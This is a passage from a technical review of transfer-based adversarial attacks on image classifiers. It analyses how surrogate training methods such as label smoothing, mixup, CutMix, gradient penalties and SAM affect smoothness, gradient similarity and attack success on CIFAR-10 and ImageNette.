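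$$\log\frac{(1-p)(m-1)}{p}.$$

For ten classes, this lead is 4.4 at $p=0.1$ and 2.2 at $p=0.5$. If the lead grows beyond that, training pushes it back down.

The attacker normally uses the loss for the correct label without smoothing. Its input gradient is

$$\nabla_x\ell=\sum_{k\neq y} f_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y\big).$$

Each wrong class contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability. For a photograph of a cat, a standard network might give "dog" most of the probability it doesn't give "cat", so the gradient points mainly from cat towards dog. A network that fits smoothed labels gives all nine wrong classes the same probability, so the gradient points towards their average.

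A rough calculation, not from the paper, shows how much this reweighting could matter. Suppose the gradients of the ten scores are equally long and perpendicular to each other, and a single wrong class dominates in the standard network. Giving all wrong classes equal weight then produces a gradient that has a cosine of 0.75 with the old one. If nothing else changed, a surrogate's cosine with a standard target would fall by about a quarter.

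On CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowers the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a ResNet18 surrogate and a standard VGG16 target from 0.141 to 0.047. Reweighting alone would lower it only to about 0.105, so the gradients of the scores themselves have probably changed too.

Targeted attacks also suggest that reweighting is not the main problem. In these attacks, the attacker lowers the loss for a chosen class, and the gradient depends mainly on the scores of that class and the correct one, whether or not the surrogate was trained with smoothed labels. If reweighting were the main problem, label smoothing should therefore do relatively well here. But at 8/255 against ResNet50, the weakest label smoothing cuts targeted success from 39.4% to 9.9%, close to the 10.7% for the weakest CutMix. The two recipes are also about level in untargeted attacks.

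### Smoother surrogates that transfer worse

The table shows untargeted success rates with PGD for one target from each dataset.

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10, ResNet50: 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | ImageNette, DenseNet121: 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.3% | 79.9% | 92.8% | 17.5% | 42.7% | 81.4% |
| Label smoothing, weakest | 33.4% | 47.5% | 59.9% | 8.7% | 14.7% | 35.5% |
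| Label smoothing, strongest | 32.8% | 50.7% | 65.3% | 7.1% | 10.2% | 23.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the weakest label smoothing already causes almost all of the drop in transfer success. On ImageNette, the strongest setting lowers success further at every budget. Lower surrogate accuracy cannot explain these losses, because the weakest setting slightly raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 94.4% to 94.8%, and the strongest raised it on ImageNette, from 96.7% to 98.0%.

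Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain in smoothness to label smoothing implicitly shortening the gradient during training. Lower confidence doesn't obviously explain the gain, because it can raise curvature at the original image in the single-score model from the theory section. The gain may instead come from scores that vary less around each image.

Zhang and colleagues infer from the low success rates that the gain in smoothness may not fully offset the loss of similarity. The account alone did not predict that similarity would outweigh smoothness. It makes a clear prediction only for very small budgets, where a large loss of similarity should reduce transfer. For larger budgets, one could estimate the weights of the two effects from the other recipes and use them to predict the success rates for label smoothing, but they do not report such a test.

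They also note that transfer on CIFAR-10 does not change steadily with the strength of label smoothing, which they see as a sign of two opposing effects. The changes do follow a pattern that the account predicts. If smoothness matters more as the budget grows, the smoother surrogate should do relatively better at larger budgets. Going from the weakest to the strongest setting lowers success against ResNet50 by 0.6 points at 4/255, but raises it by 3.2 points at 8/255 and 5.4 points at 16/255. At 16/255, the increase exceeds the combined error margins for all four CIFAR-10 targets.

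Two results weaken this support. The pattern does not appear on ImageNette, although stronger label smoothing makes surrogates smoother there too. It also disappears on CIFAR-10 when AutoAttack replaces PGD. With AutoAttack at 16/255, the strongest smoothing has a lower average success rate than the weakest against all four targets, though the error margins overlap.

### Changing the attack

Zhang and colleagues used AutoAttack to check that their conclusions did not depend on PGD. The choice of attack matters considerably on CIFAR-10 for recipes that change labels. The next table compares the two attacks against ResNet50 at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and against DenseNet121 at 16/255 on ImageNette.

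| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | ImageNette, PGD | ImageNette, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.9% | 62.9% | 81.4% | 83.3% |
| Label smoothing, weakest | 47.5% | 54.3% | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| Label smoothing, strongest | 50.7% | 51.1% | 23.1% | 22.8% |
| Mixup, weakest | 57.1% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 60.5% |
| Mixup, strongest | 31.3% | 33.8% | 29.2% | 27.3% |
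| CutMix, weakest | 46.4% | 39.6% | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| CutMix, strongest | 19.5% | 21.9% | 18.3% | 16.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between standard training and the weakest label smoothing shrinks from 32.4 points with PGD to 8.6 with AutoAttack. The error margins with AutoAttack are 7.9 and 9.4 points, so the remaining gap for this target could be due to chance. Label smoothing also has a lower average against the other three targets, but those error ranges overlap too.

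Most of the narrowing comes from the standard surrogate, whose success rate drops by 17.0 points, while the label-smoothed surrogate gains only 6.8. The gaps for the weakest mixup and CutMix surrogates also shrink, from 22.8 to 14.4 points and from 33.5 to 23.3, but only because their success rates fall less with AutoAttack than the standard surrogate's does.

AutoAttack can transfer less well than PGD even though it is a stronger attack. It is stronger in the sense that it more reliably finds images that fool the model it attacks, and those images need not fool other models. Besides using a different loss function from PGD, AutoAttack in its usual form runs several attacks in turn, some based on gradients and one on random search, and adapts the step size as it goes. Each attack after the first works only on images that the surrogate still classifies correctly. AutoAttack can therefore stop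 at an image that has only just crossed into a wrong class on the surrogate, while PGD with a fixed number of steps keeps raising the loss after that point. Such a borderline image is less likely to fool a different network. Zhang and colleagues do not give their AutoAttack settings, so it is unclear how much of the drop for standard surrogates comes from early stopping.

The size of a gap therefore doesn't reliably show whether PGD disadvantages label-smoothed surrogates. A rise in a surrogate's own success rate is better evidence, because it shows that PGD missed transferable images. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, success against ResNet50 rises from 59.9% to 76.1% for the weakest label smoothing, from 49.9% to 64.1% for the strongest mixup and from 29.4% to 44.4% for the strongest CutMix. It falls from 92.8% to 83.2% for the standard surrogate.

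On ImageNette, switching from PGD to AutoAttack does not help label smoothing. At 16/255, the gap between the weakest setting and standard training even grows slightly against all four targets, for example from 45.9 to 50.5 points against DenseNet121. The CutMix gaps also stay the same or grow against DenseNet121, and only the weak mixup gap shrinks. A poor match between PGD and the surrogate may explain much of the loss from label smoothing on CIFAR-10, but it does not explain the loss on ImageNette.

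The choice of attack also affects the comparison between label smoothing and mixup. On CIFAR-10, label-smoothed surrogates have a slightly higher cosine similarity with VGG16 (0.047 against 0.035) and a smoother loss, so they should transfer better if smoothness and gradient similarity explain transfer. With PGD at 8/255, however, the weakest mixup does better against VGG16, by 49.1% to 44.8%. With AutoAttack, label smoothing does better, as predicted, by 49.7% to 40.6%, though the error margins overlap. The comparison is approximate because the paper does not give the strengths used for the cosine measurements.

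### Weakened gradients

Work on defences offers one reason PGD might do badly on label-smoothed surrogates. Goibert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, reported that label smoothing makes networks harder to fool with several common attacks, and treated it as a defence that requires little computation. Later work suggests that some of this robustness is only apparent. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes label smoothing as a possible cause of gradient masking, in which the gradient at an image is a poor guide to nearby adversarial images. It combines label smoothing with a simple form of adversarial training and shows that gradient masking can make the resulting model look more robust than it is.

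Masking is a particular problem for the account because *Guidance Through Surrogate* also links label smoothing to smooth loss surfaces. A surrogate whose loss is very flat near an image counts as smooth, but it may give the attacker little information about where the loss rises further away. Label smoothing could then increase measured smoothness while making the attack less effective.

A small gradient alone does not weaken PGD, because the length of PGD's steps does not depend on the gradient's size. Unless the computer rounds the gradient to zero, label smoothing can weaken PGD only by making the gradient point in an unhelpful direction. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that images crafted on a standard network fooled a label-smoothed network but not two adversarially trained networks. The paper infers that label smoothing mostly redirects the gradient, so that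 attacks that follow it fail, without removing the adversarial images.

Zhang and colleagues tested altered targets, and their results fit this explanation well. They trained VGG16 targets with label smoothing, mixup or CutMix, and compared a standard surrogate with one trained the same way as the target.

| Target's training | Cosine, standard surrogate | Cosine, matched surrogate | Success, standard surrogate | Success, matched surrogate |
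|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 0.014 | 0.022 | 72.3% | 46.7% |
| Mixup | 0.038 | 0.160 | 69.3% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | 0.056 | 0.064 | 79.5% | 54.6% |

In all three cases, the matched surrogate has higher gradient similarity than the standard one but a lower success rate. For mixup and CutMix, a loss of smoothness could explain this, since both recipes mostly make CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth. That explanation doesn't work for label smoothing, where the matched surrogate is smoother than the standard one and slightly more similar to the target, yet its success rate is 25.6 points lower. Of the label-smoothing results, this one conflicts most directly with the account.

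The conflict disappears if PGD is ineffective on the label-smoothed surrogate, because Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to surrogates on which the attack works. They do not report how often PGD fools each kind of surrogate. Across all their CIFAR-10 surrogates, success on the surrogate correlates at only 0.11 with transfer to ResNet50 at 8/255, which suggests that failed attacks are not a common reason for poor transfer. A correlation across all recipes could still hide a problem specific to label smoothing. Measuring transfer only on images that fool the surrogate would show whether failed attacks explain the conflict.

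The gradients of the two label-smoothed networks have a cosine of only 0.022, which also fits poorly with the distribution-shift hypothesis. If training on the same altered data aligned the networks' gradients, we would expect a higher cosine, like the 0.160 between two mixup-trained networks. Label smoothing seems to make gradients at the original image less consistent between networks, rather than moving them towards a new shared direction.

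### Lost information about similar classes

Label smoothing may also affect transfer by changing what the surrogate learns about the wrong classes. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) examines the penultimate layer of networks trained with and without label smoothing. The final layer's weights for each class work like a template that the network compares with the image's features. Label smoothing encourages the features of each training image to be close to the correct class's template and equally far from all the others.

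One plot compared the network's features for images of two similar dog breeds, toy and miniature poodles, and a fish, the tench. With standard labels, poodle images varied in how close their features were to those of a tench. With label smoothing, this variation almost vanished. Images of the same class formed a tight cluster and had nearly the same relationship to the other classes.

The loss of useful information shows up in distillation, where a student network learns from a teacher network's output probabilities. In one experiment with handwritten digits, a teacher trained with label smoothing had an error rate of 0.59%, compared with 0.67% for one trained with standard labels and dropout, another form of regularization. But the label-smoothed teacher's student did worse, with an error rate of 0.91% compared with 0.74% for the other teacher's student.

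Müller and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks, but the same loss of information could plausibly make a surrogate less useful for transfer attacks. If many networks score "dog" above the other wrong classes for a certain cat image, pushing the image towards "dog" should fool many of them. A surrogate that scores all wrong classes equally gives the attacker less information about which direction is likely to fool other networks.

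There are reasons to doubt this explanation. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) argues that tight clusters also move similar classes further apart, making their features easier to distinguish, rather than only erasing information. The added distance could be a separate obstacle for an attacker, because an image would have to move further in the surrogate's feature space to reach a similar class. The explanation also does not obviously fit ImageNette, where label smoothing greatly harms transfer even though the ten classes, such as tench, church and parachute, have little in common.

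### Soft labels from a teacher network

If uniform soft labels are harmful because they carry no information about individual images, more informative soft labels should do better. Yang, Xiao and Yu tested such labels in *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge* (2022). Their Dark Surrogate Model, described in the previous section, is based on "dark knowledge", a term from earlier work on distillation for the information in a teacher's soft labels.

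Their ImageNet experiments isolate the effect of the labels, which Zhang and colleagues' experiments do not. Adversarial examples made on a ResNet18 surrogate with standard training fooled the public network Inception-ResNet-v2 66.4% of the time. Training the surrogate with CutMix and its usual area-based labels lowered this to 57.4%. Training it on CutMix images with the teacher's labels instead raised it to 84.0%. The order was the same for all nine targets. The two CutMix surrogates were trained on the same kind of mixed images, so the large difference between them must come from the labels.

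On CIFAR-10, the teacher's labels barely improved transfer unless the training images were also mixed. Attacks from a ResNet18 surrogate on DenseNet121 succeeded 73.0% of the time with standard training, 74.1% with teacher labels alone and 90.7% with teacher labels and CutMix. The likely reason is that a CIFAR-10 teacher gives nearly all the probability to one class on its own training images, so its labels are almost the same as standard ones, while on mixed images it spreads the probability more. In a face recognition experiment, teacher labels alone raised the success rate of attacks that impersonate another person from 60.6% to 69.9% against the ArcFace system, and adding CutMix raised it to 76.8%.

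Yang and colleagues did not measure smoothness or gradient similarity, but their results provide some indirect evidence about both. On CIFAR-10, they used an attack that takes a single step along the signs of the gradient. The surrogate's curvature cannot change the direction of that step, so the rise from 73.0% to 90.7% suggests that the surrogate's initial gradient became better aligned with the target's. On ImageNet, the same kind of attack gained 9.8 points against Inception-ResNet-v2, while a ten-step attack with momentum gained 22.6. Better initial alignment combined with a smoother loss would produce this pattern, although the multi-step attack could also gain more for other reasons.

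If similarity did improve, it did so with training images and labels that both differed greatly from the target's. The distribution-shift hypothesis would then need a measure of distance by which a teacher's labels are closer to the original data than uniform or area-based labels are. Such a measure is conceivable, since the teacher was trained on the original data, but Zhang and colleagues do not provide one.

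The teacher may also help for reasons unrelated to similar classes. A student that imitates another network could end up with gradients that partly resemble its teacher's, much as an attack on two surrogates at once follows directions that both share. Consistent with this, a DenseNet121 surrogate fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 in 94.5% of cases with a ResNet18 teacher, but 89.6% with a DenseNet121 teacher. A student can apparently also benefit from its teacher's weak adversarial training. When Yang and colleagues used a slightly robust ResNet18 as the teacher, the student's targeted attacks on Inception-v3 succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 46.2% for the teacher's own attacks.

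Shuffling the teacher's probabilities among the wrong classes would distinguish between the two explanations. It would keep the labels equally soft and leave the correct class's probability unchanged, but remove the information about which classes resemble the image. If a surrogate trained on these labels transferred as poorly as one trained with label smoothing, the loss of that information would probably be why label smoothing hurts transfer.

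## Controlled experiments: gradient penalties, SAM and other regularization

The training methods covered so far change the surrogate's training images or labels. A regularizer changes only the training objective, so the distribution-shift hypothesis gives no reason to expect it to reduce gradient similarity. A regularizer that smooths the loss should therefore improve transfer.

Zhang and colleagues tested four regularizers, and in most comparisons all four produced better surrogates than standard training. But the smoothest surrogates were not always the best. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) smoothed the loss less than penalties on input gradients, but it raised gradient similarity more and was the best single method on CIFAR-10. Combining SAM with a penalty on the derivatives of the class scores produced even better surrogates on both datasets.

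### Two penalties on the input and two on the weights

The input-gradient penalty adds the length of the input gradient to the loss for each training image:

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x,y)\|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The Jacobian penalty acts on the class scores $z(x)$ instead of the loss:

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x z(x)\|_F.$$

The Jacobian $\nabla_x z$ contains the derivative of every score with respect to every pixel value, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

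The other two regularizers look for flat regions in the space of weights, where a small change to the weights $\theta$ barely changes the average training loss $L$. The weight-gradient penalty minimizes

$$L(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|^2,$$

while SAM minimizes the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\rho} L(\theta+v).$$

Finding that maximum exactly is too expensive, so SAM approximates it at each training step:

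1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
2. Move the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

For small $\rho$, the maximum is approximately $L(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|$. SAM is therefore closely related to the weight-gradient penalty in theory, although the two perform quite differently in the experiments.

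It is less obvious why flatness in the weights should make the loss smooth in the pixels. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Dherin and colleagues (2022) that pressure on weight gradients carries over to input gradients. The first layer of a simple network shows how. Suppose that this layer multiplies the image by a matrix $W$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The input gradient is $W^\top g$, and the gradient with respect to $W$ is $g\,x^\top$, whose length is $\|g\|\,\|x\|$. It follows that

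$$\|\nabla_x\ell\|\ \le\ \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W\ell\|,$$

where $\|W\|$ is the most that $W$ can stretch any vector. For a single image, a short weight gradient therefore limits the input gradient.

However, the weight-gradient penalty applies to an average over many images. Their individual gradients can cancel out, so the average can be small even though each image still has a large input gradient. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found that the effect does carry over from weights to inputs, but is marginal and unstable.

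### From a small gradient to small curvature

Smoothness in the account means low curvature, but the input-gradient penalty acts on the gradient. Penalizing curvature directly would require second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, which are expensive to compute. Zhang and colleagues connect the two with a chain of approximations:

$$\lambda_{\max}(\nabla_x^2\ell)\ \le\ \|\nabla_x^2\ell\|_F\ \approx\ \|\nabla_x\ell\,(\nabla_x\ell)^\top\|_F\ =\ \|\nabla_x\ell\|^2.$$

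The first step is valid whenever the largest eigenvalue is positive. The second replaces the Hessian with the gradient's product with itself, so a small gradient appears to guarantee low curvature.

This replacement is exact only as an average over labels drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. For the correct label alone, it can be far off. In the single-score model from the theory section, the ratio of curvature to squared gradient length is $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. For the image with a score of 2, the curvature is about 7 times the squared gradient length at $k=1$ and about 400 times at $k=3$. The replacement is therefore least accurate on the images the network classifies most confidently, and a well-trained surrogate classifies most of its training images with high confidence.

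Approximating curvature by squared gradient length also conflicts with the argument that adversarial training lowers curvature. That argument assumes the gradient is zero at each training image. Under the approximation, the curvature there would already be zero, and adversarial training would have nothing to reduce.

A network can also satisfy the input-gradient penalty without becoming a better surrogate. In the single-score model, raising $k$ from 1 to 3 shortens the gradient by a factor of 16, but the attacker still gets the same adversarial images. The Jacobian penalty closes this route because it acts on the scores, whose derivatives grow with $k$. It also controls the loss gradient, since for cross-entropy

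$$\|\nabla_x\ell\|\ \le\ \sqrt{2}\,\|\nabla_x z\|_F.$$

The reverse does not hold. A confident network can have a short loss gradient and a large Jacobian.

Despite the weak derivation, both input penalties lower measured curvature. They produced the smoothest surrogates on both datasets, with little variation between training runs. The two weight regularizers also generally produced smoother surrogates than standard training, but by a much smaller margin, especially on CIFAR-10.

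### The smoothest surrogates are not always the best

The table shows untargeted success rates with PGD for one strength of each regularizer.

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10, ResNet50: 4/255 | 8/255 | CIFAR-10, DenseNet121: 4/255 | 8/255 | ImageNette, DenseNet121: 8/255 | ImageNette, MobileNetV2: 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.3% | 79.9% | 70.7% | 93.0% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
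| Input-gradient penalty | 62.3% | 96.0% | 63.7% | 96.9% | 85.6% | 65.2% |
| Jacobian penalty | 74.2% | 94.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 87.0% | 67.6% |
| Weight-gradient penalty | 64.9% | 94.2% | 62.8% | 92.8% | 51.1% | 20.7% |
| SAM | 76.1% | 97.5% | 88.5% | 99.6% | 72.8% | 42.3% |

SAM sometimes beats the input penalties, which would not happen if smoothness alone decided transfer. On CIFAR-10, it beats the input-gradient penalty in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons by Zhang and colleagues' count. (Their rounded figures show ten wins, a tie and a loss, with success rates above 99% in the tie and the loss.) It also beats the Jacobian penalty in 11 of 12. On ImageNette, however, SAM loses to the input-gradient penalty in 11 of 12 comparisons and to the Jacobian penalty in all 12.

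Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence against Demontis and colleagues' earlier advice to use the most strongly regularized surrogate. They suggest that the regularizers also affect gradient similarity differently, and their CIFAR-10 measurements support this. For a surrogate with standard training, the average cosine similarity between its gradients and those of a standard VGG16 target is 0.141. It is 0.139 with the input-gradient penalty, 0.185 with the Jacobian penalty and 0.196 with SAM. The table of these values does not cover ImageNette, so the reversal there has no equally direct explanation.

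One possible explanation is the length of the attack path. A change of 8/255 to every pixel value has a Euclidean length of 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 on an ImageNette image. The gradient could change direction much more over the longer distance, which would make smoothness more useful. However, smoothness correlates less strongly with transfer on ImageNette than on CIFAR-10 in most of the paper's comparisons, which counts against this explanation.

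The reversal might also come from the choice of strengths. For ImageNette, the success rates for SAM and the weight-gradient penalty come from the weakest of the five strengths tested. A stronger SAM setting might have closed the gap with the input-gradient penalty. The input-gradient penalty's success rate also varied greatly between training runs on ImageNette, with an error margin of 16.4 points against MobileNetV2 at 8/255. Its 22.9-point lead over SAM there exceeds the combined error margins, but its 3.8-point lead against VGG16 does not.

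The input-gradient penalty also provides the cleanest test of smoothness, because on CIFAR-10 it made the surrogate much smoother while leaving the cosine with VGG16 almost unchanged. Transfer to VGG16 rose from 42.3% to 55.6% at 4/255 and from 71.4% to 93.2% at 8/255, as expected if smoothness helps when similarity stays the same. Better accuracy cannot explain the gain, since the penalty lowered the surrogate's test accuracy from 94.4% to 92.8%.

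### A ranking that reverses with the perturbation budget

Against DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10, attacks from a surrogate trained with an input-gradient penalty succeed less often than attacks from a standard surrogate at a budget of 4/255 (63.7% vs. 70.7%) but more often at 8/255 (96.9% vs. 93.0%). Both differences exceed the combined error margins. In targeted attacks, the penalty also lowers success at 4/255, from 34.9% to 28.8%, and raises it at 8/255, from 68.8% to 75.2%.

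The change in the surrogates' ranking between the two budgets is the account's best success. The surrogates and the target are the same at both budgets, and so are their smoothness and gradient similarity. A theory that gives each surrogate one fixed quality score can't explain the change. The account can explain it if the penalized surrogate is smoother but less similar to DenseNet121, because smoothness should matter more as the budget grows. With AutoAttack, the averages reverse in the same way, though the error margins overlap.

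A rival explanation is that a budget of 4/255 may be too small to fool the penalized surrogate itself on many images, since a network with small input gradients is harder to fool. The penalized surrogate's success rates at that budget seem to be limited in this way. Across the four targets, they range only from 55.6% to 63.7%, compared with 42.3% to 70.7% for standard training and 64.3% to 88.5% for SAM. If the attack fails on the surrogate for a third of the images, most of those attacks will also fail on a target with very similar gradients. At 8/255, the limit would disappear.

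Reporting how often the attack fools each surrogate would help distinguish the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to effective attacks, so if the rival explanation is right, the result at 4/255 would not be evidence for or against that claim.

A comparison between SAM and the Jacobian penalty fits the account less well. The Jacobian penalty should give the smoother surrogate, and its cosine with VGG16 is slightly lower, so it should do relatively better at large budgets. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it does relatively worse. Against VGG16, the Jacobian penalty leads by 30.3% to 25.2% at 4/255, but SAM leads by 90.9% to 88.9% at 16/255. The lead shifts the same way against ResNet50 and InceptionV3, and SAM is 5.0 points ahead on both at 16/255. The penalty in these experiments was the second-weakest of the five that Zhang and colleagues tried, so this surrogate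 may not be much smoother than SAM's. It is hard to say how serious the conflict is without the surrogate's measured curvature alongside its success rates.

### Combining SAM with an input penalty

If SAM mainly improves similarity and the input penalties mainly improve smoothness, training with both should produce better surrogates than either alone. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding each input penalty to SAM. This is stronger evidence than comparing existing training methods, because they used this hypothesis to choose the combinations and then measured whether transfer improved.

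The table ranks the CIFAR-10 surrogates by their average cosine with a standard VGG16 target and shows their untargeted success rates against it.

| Surrogate's training | Average cosine | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.139 | 55.6% | 93.2% | 99.7% |
| Standard | 0.141 | 42.3% | 71.4% | 90.6% |
| Weight-gradient penalty | 0.153 | 52.5% | 87.1% | 98.7% |
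| SAM + input-gradient penalty | 0.153 | 58.2% | 95.5% | 99.9% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 65.8% | 91.3% | 98.3% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3% | 94.1% | 99.7% |
| SAM + Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 70.1% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

SAM combined with the Jacobian penalty behaves as predicted. Zhang and colleagues report that it improves both smoothness and similarity, and it has the highest cosine similarity in the table. At 8/255, it fools ResNet50 in 98.6% of cases, compared with 97.5% for SAM alone and 94.1% for the Jacobian penalty alone. The gain is larger in targeted attacks on ResNet50 at the same budget, where there is more room for improvement. There it reaches 85.5%, about 10 points above either method alone. It also beats both in all 12 untargeted comparisons on ImageNette.

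Although SAM and the input-gradient penalty each work well separately, combining them does worse than SAM alone at 4/255 against all four CIFAR-10 targets. Success falls from 76.1% to 64.7% on ResNet50 and from 88.5% to 65.4% on DenseNet121. Lower gradient similarity may explain this, because adding the penalty cuts SAM's cosine similarity to VGG16 from 0.196 to 0.153. At 8/255, where smoothness should matter more, the combination overtakes SAM against VGG16. The same limit on success at small budgets could also apply here, since the combined surrogate's four success rates at 4/255 are also close together, between 58.2% and 65.4%.

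The rest of the table shows a similar change with the budget. At 4/255, surrogates with a higher cosine mostly transfer better, but at 8/255 the input-gradient penalty overtakes the Jacobian penalty despite a much lower cosine. These comparisons assume that the cosines and success rates come from surrogates trained at the same regularization strengths, which the paper does not make clear.

Smoothness seems to be especially important against a slightly robust target. Against the VGG16 adversarially trained at strength 0.01, the input-gradient penalty succeeds in 91.2% of cases, compared with 89.2% for SAM with the Jacobian penalty, 83.5% for the Jacobian penalty alone and 79.3% for SAM alone. The input-gradient penalty does best even though it gives the lowest cosine similarity of the four with an adversarially trained VGG16. The best choice of surrogate may therefore depend on whether the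 attacker expects a robust or a standard target.

### Choosing a surrogate without seeing the target

Since an attacker cannot measure similarity to the target, Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the gradients of the attacker's own surrogates. Among networks with the same architecture, SAM was the only training method whose gradients aligned better with every other method's than those of standard training did. Gradients from the two input penalties and adversarial training aligned particularly well with one another, perhaps because all three methods directly affect how the network responds to pixel changes.

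To justify applying these results to other architectures, they point out that angles between gradients obey the triangle inequality. This gives very little information at the angles involved. If a SAM surrogate's gradient is 60 degrees from a standard network's, and the standard network's is 82 degrees from the target's, the angle between the SAM surrogate's gradient and the target's could be anything from 22 to 142 degrees. The better empirical support for the method is that SAM also had a high cosine similarity with VGG16.

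### Why SAM might raise gradient similarity

Altered data may lower gradient similarity, but the distribution-shift hypothesis cannot explain why SAM's gradients align better with the target's, because SAM trains on the same data as a standard surrogate. The regularized surrogates in the table also use unchanged images and labels, yet their gradient cosine similarity to the target ranges from 0.139 to 0.219.

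Zhang and colleagues conjecture that SAM finds a single network that behaves like an average over many networks. They draw on Möllenhoff and Khan (2023), who relate SAM to Bayesian learning, which uses a distribution of plausible weights instead of one setting. Other studies had found that attacking several networks drawn from such a distribution improves transfer, so attacking one SAM network might have a similar effect.

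Averaging can raise the cosine because it preserves what the gradients have in common and cancels some of what is particular to each network. Suppose that the gradients of $N$ surrogates and the target all have the same length and a cosine of $c$ with one another. The average of the surrogates' gradients then has a cosine with the target's gradient of

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{\big(1+(N-1)c\big)/N}}.$$

With $c=0.141$, this is 0.187 for two surrogates and 0.216 for three, and it approaches 0.375 as the number of surrogates grows. SAM's 0.196 would therefore match an average over two or three independent networks. This comparison is only illustrative, because SAM perturbs the weights only slightly. Networks that close together probably have similar gradients, so averaging over them should help less.

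Zhang and colleagues call their interpretation "merely intuitive and speculative". One could test it by adding small random changes to a standard surrogate's weights, averaging the resulting gradients and measuring the cosine similarity between this average and the target's gradient. If the interpretation is correct, the average should recover part of SAM's advantage.

Training the surrogate with SAM improves transfer more than smoothing the attack with momentum, which averages the attack's direction over successive steps. Against ResNet50 at a perturbation budget of 4/255, a standard surrogate with momentum had a success rate of 58.4%, while a SAM surrogate reached 76.1% without momentum and 82.3% with it. This fits the measured rise in gradient similarity under SAM, since momentum cannot change the surrogate's initial gradient.

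Further training can easily remove the benefit. LGV (large geometric vicinity) fine-tunes a trained surrogate at a high, constant learning rate and attacks several of the resulting networks together. Zhang and colleagues applied it to standard surrogates, SAM surrogates and surrogates trained with both SAM and the Jacobian penalty. They fine-tuned each with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training algorithm, and also with SAM, with or without the Jacobian penalty.

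When surrogates trained with SAM and the Jacobian penalty were fine-tuned with plain SGD, their targeted success against ResNet50 at 8/255 fell from 85.4% to 70.5%, even though the attacker then had several networks instead of one. Fine-tuning them with SAM and the penalty instead raised it to 90.0%. A few more rounds of SGD also removed SAM's advantage in targeted attacks on DenseNet121 at 4/255, where the SGD ensembles reached 53.4% from a standard starting point and 51.3% from a SAM starting point.

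Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAM finds a region of weight space that favours transfer, and that SGD at a high learning rate moves the weights out of it. They base this on the change in success rates. Measuring smoothness and gradient cosine similarity before and after fine-tuning would show which of them SGD reduces.

### Early stopping and flat weights

Ordinary training may also pass through the good region and then leave it. Earlier studies had found that attacks transfer better when the attacker stops training the surrogate early. To find out why, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, in *Going Further* (2023), attacked a ResNet50 surrogate after every pass through the CIFAR-10 training data. They trained it for 150 passes and divided the learning rate by ten after passes 50 and 100. Against each of nine targets, the best surrogate came from between passes 51 and 55, just after the first cut.

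Transfer peaked soon after a single cut to the learning rate, whether the cut came after epoch 50, 75, 100 or 125. A cut after epoch 25 did not produce the same peak, apparently because the network had not finished its initial learning. Without a cut, transfer reached a plateau. On ImageNet, the best surrogates also came from shortly after a cut, except against two vision transformers, where transfer levelled off at a low rate.

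Gubri and colleagues tested an existing explanation that networks learn robust features first and fragile ones later, so a network stopped early would resemble the slightly robust surrogates that Springer and colleagues studied. They used two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly fragile ones. Transfer rose and fell at about the same times on both. If the explanation were right, it should have fallen throughout training on the robust version and kept rising on the fragile one. An early-stopped surrogate trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 was also the best choice against targets trained on either version.

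They propose flatness in weight space as an alternative. The largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the weights dropped immediately after each cut in the learning rate, then slowly rose as transfer declined. They picture training as a descent into a valley. If SGD continues, it eventually settles into a deep, narrow hole, where the representation is too specific to transfer well.

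Cutting the learning rate changes many properties of a network at once, so coinciding changes in flatness and transfer do not show that flatness causes transfer. Training explicitly for flatness is a better test. SAM surrogates transferred better than SGD surrogates and did not need early stopping. A version of SAM with an unusually large $\rho$, which Gubri and colleagues call RFN, beat early stopping by up to 47 percentage points.

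This supports the two-quantity account only indirectly. They measured sharpness with respect to the weights, not the pixels, and they inferred similarity from transfer by treating better transfer as a sign of more similar representations. That inference assumes similarity and transfer are connected, so it cannot show that similarity explains transfer. Their results also matter for the baseline in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. If standard surrogates get worse late in training, some of SAM's advantage after 200 passes may come from avoiding that decline, and a copy of the standard surrogate from earlier in training would be a stronger competitor.

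### Learning rate, weight decay and batch size

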